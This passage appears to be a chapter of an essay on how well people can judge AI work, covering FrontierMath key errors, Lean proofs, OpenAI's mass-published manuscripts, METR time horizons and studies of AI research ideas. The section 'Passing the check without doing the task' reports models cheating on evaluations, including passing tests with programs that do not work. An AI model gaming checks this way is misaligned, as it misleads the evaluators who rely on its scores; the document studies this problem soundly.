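FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024, *FrontierMath*) developed it with more than 60 mathematicians. Each answer is a large number or other mathematical object that a system has less than a 1% chance of guessing, and a program compares the system's answer with the answer key. Other experts reviewed every problem, but a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

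This estimate was much too low. In May 2026 the research group that runs the test was reviewing it again with the help of AI, and had found possible fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The group believed that most of these flags were valid, but had people review the problems thoroughly before changing the scores. It eventually corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

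If 42% of the problems in the earlier sample also had errors, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have been stricter in 2026. Still, the reviewers were expert mathematicians looking for mistakes, in a subject where mistakes are unambiguous. Presumably a reviewer who follows an author's solution to a very hard problem often makes the same mistake as the author.

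Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and reports that all scores were higher on the corrected version while the models' order stayed similar. Errors in the key should have this effect if they are independent of the models' own errors, since every model that solves an affected problem loses a mark. They also limit how high a score can go. Tier 4, the hardest part, originally had 50 problems, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of them. If the old key marked right answers to all 19 as wrong, a perfect system would have scored 62%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version.

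An AI system that helps to correct an answer key can bias the key in its own favour. If reviewers look only at problems where a strong model disagrees with the key, nearly every change they make will raise that model's score, and they will never find a mistake that the model and the key share. Having people check the flagged problems, as Epoch AI did, guards against false alarms but doesn't uncover these shared mistakes.

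The mathematicians who missed these errors could apparently confirm them once somebody pointed them out. Experts may therefore be able to maintain an answer key for systems better than they are when each objection leads to a particular line they can check, but they have nothing comparable to check in the case of the invisible cancer.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Evaluators do not need an answer key if the system has to supply a proof that a computer can check. Such a proof, called a certificate, is usually written in Lean. The writer first states the theorem, using definitions also written in Lean, and then gives the steps. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps.

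A Lean proof can be far too long for anyone to read. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep earlier result, but nobody had yet put that result into Lean.

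A person still has to check the formal statement, and a small omission can change what it means. Fermat's last theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$x^n+y^n=z^n$$

when $n$ is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If someone states the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to add that they must be positive, a system can "disprove" it with $0^3+1^3=1^3$. Lean will accept this, quite correctly, because the statement in the file is false.

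Any mathematician would notice that slip, but a research problem may rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one can change the theorem. Epoch AI faced this difficulty when it tested AI systems on 68 of Erdős's unsolved problems. Fifty already had Lean versions from a Google project, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. They passed Epoch AI's first review, but it says its staff are not Lean experts and there may still be errors. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one by finding a counterexample. A counterexample is a good reason to reread the formal statement, since a conjecture with a missing condition is often easy to refute.

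Lean also can't show whether a theorem matters. A system could collect a million verified theorems by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. Epoch AI relied on the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, to pick the ones he considered significant and difficult. It calls this approach highly subjective.

A correct answer can fail here too. Each system had $300 and 72 hours per problem, so one that found a brilliant proof but couldn't formalize it in Lean within those limits would have scored nothing.

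### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem when it has survived enough examination and use by other mathematicians, not because it has a written proof. Mathematicians, they said, read one another's proofs, explain them to colleagues, look for simpler versions and use the theorems in their own work. In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

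They criticized the idea of proving by computer that a program is correct. They argued that such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would want to discuss them, and the proofs would never go through the process that makes a theorem believable. They also pointed out that people's requirements for a program start out informal, and that no formal method can turn them into a formal statement.

This seems right about how mathematicians usually come to trust a result, but it doesn't follow that we have no reason to trust a proof that nobody has read. The topologists' dispute is at least as much evidence against the social process as for it, because one of the two proofs must have been wrong, and experts with every reason to find the mistake couldn't. If both groups had written their proofs in Lean, starting from the same definitions, Lean would have rejected the wrong one at the faulty step.

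Lean has also been through a social process, in which many people have used it and studied how it works. They can rely on it for proofs they will never read, much as they rely on a calculator. Epoch AI assumes Lean has some bugs, but expects it to accept a false proof only very rarely. However, this reply does not answer the point about informal requirements.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families, because some give a second proof of a result or draw out its consequences. Only some have proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain mistakes.

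Two reports give different percentages for Lean proofs but probably refer to much the same proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives about 42% of the main results, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Those 162 are about 44% of 372, which is close to the first figure.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean would reject an argument with a sign error of that kind, but it would not catch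 a wrong citation. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but this figure doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts so soon.

On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42% as the share of main results with Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean versions. A group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but had not endorsed the findings when they came out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

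Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. If he had deleted one with a sound Lean proof, he would have rejected a correct answer because it was badly written, as the argument against expert judges predicts. But manuscripts without Lean proofs can only be checked by reading them, and Infobae reports that one mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

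A Lean proof may also not match its accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, the problem is solved, but anyone who reads the paper to learn how will be reading a proof that Lean didn't check.

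Lean can't show whether the 372 families of results are important, either. OpenAI decided which results were worth publishing. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted whether anybody at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model was posing its own problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 by 4,000 suggests a success rate of about 9%, but one family may answer several problems, and OpenAI may have left out correct results that it considered minor.

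OpenAI has since treated one result more cautiously. In late October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, exists as a mathematical object. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has given it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. This is close to the process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, except that only five people can take part for now.

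### Passing the check without doing the task

The checks described so far went wrong by accident, but an AI system may also pass a check without doing the task it is meant to test. Evaluators call this cheating, whether or not the system intends to deceive anybody. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes came across the original developers' solution, and METR excluded those attempts. Training can make the problem worse. In the study by Wen and colleagues, it taught models to pass two easy tests with programs that didn't work.

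The way evaluators count cheating can change a measurement by a factor of about 24. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

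Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes 45 properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 35.

| How the evaluators count cheating | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| They leave those attempts out | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| As success | 65 of 100 | 65% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is below 50%, which puts tasks of this length beyond the model's horizon rather than within it. The effect on the horizon can be very large because success rates often fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the rate drops by five percentage points each time the length doubles. If counting cheating differently raises every rate by 23 points, the horizon doubles 4.6 times, making it about 24 times as long.

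Each way of counting cheating suits a different purpose. A company deciding whether to leave the model alone with a week's work should count cheating as failure, since the work won't have been done. The resulting score may be too low for someone who wants to know what the model is capable of, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

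Cheating counts as success only if the goal was to pass the check. In Legg and Hutter's terms, a system that cheats has collected its reward in a different environment from the one its testers had in mind. An observer who knows only the score can't tell whether the system did what the testers intended or only passed the check, and the same difficulty arose with the friend driving to the airport.

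People also have to decide what counts as cheating. Looking up a published solution is cheating in an exam but often sensible in an office. A reviewer has to read what the system did and compare it with what the testers had in mind, which is a recognition test. A reviewer who doesn't notice a clever shortcut will count it as a proper success, so even the lowest of METR's three figures could be too high. The highest is doubtful because it corresponds to nearly seven working weeks, and evaluators need tasks of about that length to measure it properly.

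### How much judging is left

All of these tests depend on recognition, but the people who set an outcome test have to judge only the check, whereas an expert grader has to judge every answer. The check can then be used on any number of answers. Once mathematicians agree that a formal statement expresses Fermat's last theorem, they can use it to test a proof of any length from a system of any ability. They have to understand the question but not the answer. Since a question is often much simpler than its answer, a judge's ceiling may be much higher for questions than for answers.

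How far this helps depends on how hard it is to state what people want. Fermat's last theorem can be stated in one line, but it is much harder to state what software should do. Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified to make sure the tests fitted the description, and at least 82 of the 500 problems were still flawed. Wentworth's difficulty applies again to a good refrigerator or a good education, for which it may be impossible to write a check at all.

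If it is doubtful that a check measures the intended result, experts can examine a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose 1,000 programs pass a set of tests, and maintainers read a random 100 of them and accept 50. They would then probably accept between 40% and 60% of the 1,000, so they have corrected the score by reading a tenth of the programs. But if the programs have faults that the maintainers can't see, the corrected score will be as misleading as if they had graded all 1,000.

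To find those faults, people have to use the programs and see what breaks. A program's record in its first year is also a proxy, since the program may fail in its second. But whoever wrote the tests didn't choose how people would use the program, so the record is less likely to have the same mistakes as the tests.

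## The same work judged before and after it is tried

Experts can judge a research proposal before anyone has tried it, then judge the results afterward. Comparing the two judgments shows how reliable the first was. A group at Stanford University has done this for ideas written by people and by an AI system.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) began with a recognition test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, they asked 49 researchers who study how computers process language to propose a new way to word or organise the prompts people give AI models. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a proposal on each of the same topics. All the proposals followed one template, and another model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

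Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews of the ideas without knowing which came from people and which from AI. On average, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could be due to chance.

The reviewers' overall score for an idea correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and novel (0.73) they found it, but hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10). The human ideas also weren't the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

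### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to try some of the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it, without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and each spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

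The researchers weren't allowed to change the proposed method, but they could change details of the experiment, such as which data to use. They made an average of 2.9 changes to the human ideas and 3.1 to the AI ideas. Some changes were unavoidable. For example, one AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Reviewers rated the two groups of papers about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and gave their code the same average mark. The AI ideas therefore don't seem to have been tested carelessly, although the researchers who tried them spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas.

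Here are the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after somebody tried them:

| Measure (out of 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
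| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas serve as a control group. Their overall score also fell, so reviewers may be stricter with finished papers than with proposals, but that would affect both groups.

The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but this result is much less certain. If we count each idea once, none of the final differences is significant. If we count each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. Counting each idea once is safer, because four or five reviewers read each paper and their reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. So the experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

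Part of the fall may also be luck. In the first study, the 49 AI ideas averaged 5.48 for expected effectiveness and the 49 human ideas averaged 5.10. The AI ideas that people went on to try had averaged 6.00, and the human ones 4.83. If those ideas happened to get generous or harsh reviewers, their scores would tend to move back towards the group averages the second time, whatever the experiments found. If luck explains all of the difference between the tried ideas' scores and the group averages, we should measure the falls from 5.48 and 5.10. The AI ideas then fell by 1.36 and the human ideas by 0.32. The gap between the two falls shrinks from 1.83 points to 1.04, a little more than half its original size.

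The early scores were also poor at picking out the better ideas within each group. For effectiveness, the correlation between the scores before and after was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement among the AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas that scored higher before tended to score lower after. But with only 24 AI ideas, any correlation weaker than about 0.40 in either direction could be due to chance. The true correlation for effectiveness among the AI ideas could be as high as 0.5, which would make the early scores fairly useful.

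### What the second reviewers could see

Experts gave both the initial and the final scores, but only the second group of reviewers had evidence about how the ideas performed. The experiment therefore compares two tests of expert recognition, and doesn't show that an outcome test works better.

The effectiveness score comes closest to an outcome test, because a reviewer could decide it largely by reading the results. A 3 meant the method did about as well as existing ones, a 5 meant the results were mixed, and an 8 meant it was clearly and consistently better. On that scale, the average idea from either group did little better than existing methods.

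Even here the reviewers needed expertise. One complained that an AI idea had been compared with only the simplest alternatives, although there were well-known benchmarks. Almost any method will look effective against a weak enough alternative, and someone who didn't know the field might not have noticed the problem.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain. An idea's novelty doesn't depend on whether it works, so the experiments shouldn't have affected those scores directly. The second reviewers spent an average of 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the first, and may have recognised more earlier work. They may also have marked down everything about a method that had failed, which would be a form of outcome bias. We can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

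The researchers could have measured the results without relying on reviewers. They could have chosen the tasks and rival methods in advance, run the code, and compared how much each idea improved on its rivals with what the first reviewers predicted. That would have tested effectiveness more cleanly, but it couldn't have tested excitement, which depends partly on what experts care about.

The reviewers' comments show why the early scores were unreliable. One reviewer wrote that whether a proposal deserved publication was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Another liked a plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for it. Six of the AI ideas, but none of the human ideas, lost a human evaluation in this way. Leaving those six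 out didn't change the main result.

Judges can make these mistakes even when they are as capable as the system they are judging. Nothing suggests that the AI system was better at research than its judges, and its ideas turned out no better than theirs. The judges had trouble because a proposal doesn't contain enough information to show whether it will work. A much cleverer reviewer might have had the same trouble, just as a brilliant chemist can't always tell from a drug's formula whether it will help patients.

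An experiment supplies the missing information in a form that other people can check. Like a certificate, it takes much longer to produce than to review, in this case about 103 hours compared with less than one. However, anyone can prove that the factors of a large number are correct by multiplying them, while a four-page paper is only evidence that a method works, and its reviewers can still disagree.

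The result therefore supports premise 3, that approval stops tracking correctness, but for a different reason from the one in the argument. The first reviewers overrated a system whose ideas sounded better than they were, whereas in the invisible cancer case experts would underrate a system for being better than them.

### Newer models and other sciences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. All the ideas were about prompting, which Si and colleagues chose partly because such projects are cheap to try. A newer model might produce ideas that hold up better when tested, and reviewers might predict results more accurately in a field with better theories.

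Some evidence suggests that newer models still have a narrow range of ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, identified a few earlier studies that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models to propose an idea from the same studies. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were attempts to connect separate pieces of research, compared with 12% of the published ideas.

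A reviewer who reads one proposal at a time can't see this kind of repetition. The AI system in the first Stanford study also repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct. But the comparison by Chen and colleagues is a little unfair to the models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) points out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with, because they revise it as results come in. The models' first attempts were compared with ideas that had already been revised in this way.

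The largest survey of experts covers other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 AI models the questions asked in recent biology, medicine, chemistry and social science papers, withheld the papers' hypotheses, and had the models propose their own. The researchers then sent the papers' authors up to five of these hypotheses to rate, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt the idea.

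The scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. They were also more willing to adopt such ideas, even after the researchers controlled for those ratings. Their willingness to adopt an idea rose more with its rated probability of being true (0.31 points for each one-point increase) than with its rated novelty (0.12 points).

This looks like the judge who marks a system by how often it agrees with the judge's own answers. If so, a correct hypothesis that the author hadn't considered would tend to get a low score. But these authors had usually tested their own hypotheses before publishing, and a biologist whose experiment has just supported a hypothesis has good reason to think a similar one is true. The preference could be a bias or a sensible use of evidence, and we can't tell which without testing the AI hypotheses. The survey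 didn't test them, so it shows which hypotheses scientists approve of but can't show how often their judgments are right.

The survey also shows how easily approval can become the target. None of the ordinary AI judges that Bao and colleagues tried had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. They then trained a model on the ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time. Peer reviewers agreed with each other less often, preferring the same one of two papers 61% of the time. A developer could use such a model to select ideas that scientists will like, but nobody has shown that it selects true hypotheses.

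### Predicting results from a plan

If trying every idea is impractical, a judge who could reject the bad ones in advance would help. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models can do part of this job. They took 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results and asked 12 models whether each planned experiment was sound, meaning that it could properly test its hypothesis. They then compared the models' answers with the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

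The models approved 91.8% of the plans that the reviewers had rated highly, but also 74.0% of those rated poorly. When the researchers told the models to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, the figures fell to 36.2% and 19.9%.

The gap between the approval rates for good and bad plans was 17.8 points under the ordinary instructions and 16.3 points under the stricter ones. So the stricter instructions made the models reject more plans of both kinds without making them better at telling good plans from bad. Individual models could differ greatly from these averages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 74.6% of the good plans and 35.4% of the bad ones under the ordinary instructions, a gap of 39 points, but approved no plans under the stricter ones.

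The reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked some plans down for faults that appeared only in the results. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers called unsound. This comparison is fairer, but only one researcher judged each plan, and the reviewers' and researchers' judgments are both expert opinions.

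Soundness is also only part of what a researcher wants to know, because a well-designed experiment can show that an idea doesn't work. Si and colleagues suggest training models on earlier papers with known results to predict how effective an idea will be. But scientists tend not to publish their failures, so the training data would contain far too many successes. To test such a model, researchers would need to record its predictions for ideas that nobody has tried, and then try them. They would have to include some ideas it predicted would fail, because otherwise its rejections would go untested.

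Li and Chen report a smaller test of judging ideas from their text alone. They gave a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the untested version in ten pairs, so it chose the tested version in at most 16. Random guessing would do at least that well about 16% of the time. But some of the untested versions may really have been better.

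Another approach is to check an AI system's ideas against what experts go on to do. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* describes models that proposed designs for 2026 Formula 1 cars. The best model, GPT-5.2, made 166 proposals, which matched 10 of the 40 innovations that teams introduced before the season.

The racing teams weren't trying to judge or please the model, which is an advantage of this comparison. But it is still closer to an answer key than to an outcome test. If GPT-5.2 had invented a better wing than any team's, that wing would have counted as a miss, as AlphaGo's move 37 would have. The models also built decks for the card game Magic: The Gathering, and the researchers compared them with decks that professionals took to a tournament. A real outcome test would be fairly easy here, because somebody could play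 the models' decks and count the wins.

### Judges who had already answered the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole project, from choosing an approach to writing the paper. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

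Before the experiment, the researchers asked a dozen of their collaborators what would happen. Nine of the 11 who answered the question on engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem but one. The collaborators were better at predicting the research. Their median estimate gave an agent a 30% chance of writing a paper good enough for even a weak acceptance.

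As in the Stanford experiment, the ideas were judged more favorably before they were tried than after. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave them up within hours and wrote papers about why nothing had worked. The cause may be different this time. In the Stanford experiment, people carried out the AI system's ideas, so a poor result counted against the idea, whereas these agents tested their own hypotheses, which might have produced useful results if more capable researchers had tested them.

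The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had chosen themselves. They also co-authored the evaluation, and some members of the team that designed it are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The evaluation covered only two projects, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it was run on one of them.

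Even so, these verdicts are more convincing than most expert opinions because others can check the reasons for them. One agent tried six ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, found that none worked well and concluded that no such method would. The author who reviewed the paper called this "a huge leap", and anyone who knows what the agent tried can see that he is right. An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had raised the same objection. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which anyone can check without using judgement.

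The AI reviewer didn't recommend accepting any draft, but this is only weak evidence that AI judges are better than *SoundnessBench* implies. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

The experiment is a good example of a recognition test in which the judges are better at the task than the agents they judge. The authors had spent months on the questions, and the agents did worse than they had. We can learn little from this experiment about how the authors would judge an agent that had found a better answer than theirs. Their knowledge of the question might help them see the answer's merits, or their attachment to their own method might prevent them from seeing those merits.

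### Training on pain instead of expert grades

Doctors use X-rays to judge how badly arthritis has damaged a knee, but some patients have much more pain than the visible damage seems to explain. In the United States, Black patients report more pain on average than white patients whose knees look equally damaged. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the knee may show signs of the cause, but the usual grading system doesn't include them.

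Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility by training a model to predict how much pain patients said they were in, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They trained it on X-rays from 2,877 people and checked it on another 1,295, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. Another review, *Assessing Pain Research*, reports that the model's predictions of pain were 61% better than those from the traditional measures. They also accounted for about five times as much of the racial difference in pain.

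The 61% is a relative figure. If the traditional grade explained 10% of the differences in pain between patients, for example, a model that did 61% better would explain about 16% and leave most of them unexplained. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* also overstates the result when it describes the model as having eliminated the racial disparities, because a model can explain five times as much of a gap as the traditional grade does without explaining all of it.

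The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the radiologists. They were grading arthritis, not predicting pain, and might have predicted pain better if asked. The experiment shows that the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades left out, but not that the grades were wrong. Training a model to copy the grades would not have rewarded it for learning that information, and a model that used it would have looked less accurate when scored against the grades.

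The research proposals had the opposite problem. The first reviewers at Stanford couldn't have found the results in the text, because nobody had done the experiments. In the knee study, the picture contained the information, but the experts' grading system didn't use it. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that training on clinicians' decisions limits a model to their current performance, and recommends that developers use results such as deaths or patients' own reports where they can.

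Patients' reports are also much quicker to collect than the second scans in the invisible cancer case, since a doctor can just ask whether a knee hurts. But they are a proxy too, and two people with the same injury may describe it differently. Predicting their answers with a model doesn't establish what is causing the pain or who would benefit from surgery. Establishing who would benefit would take a randomised trial.
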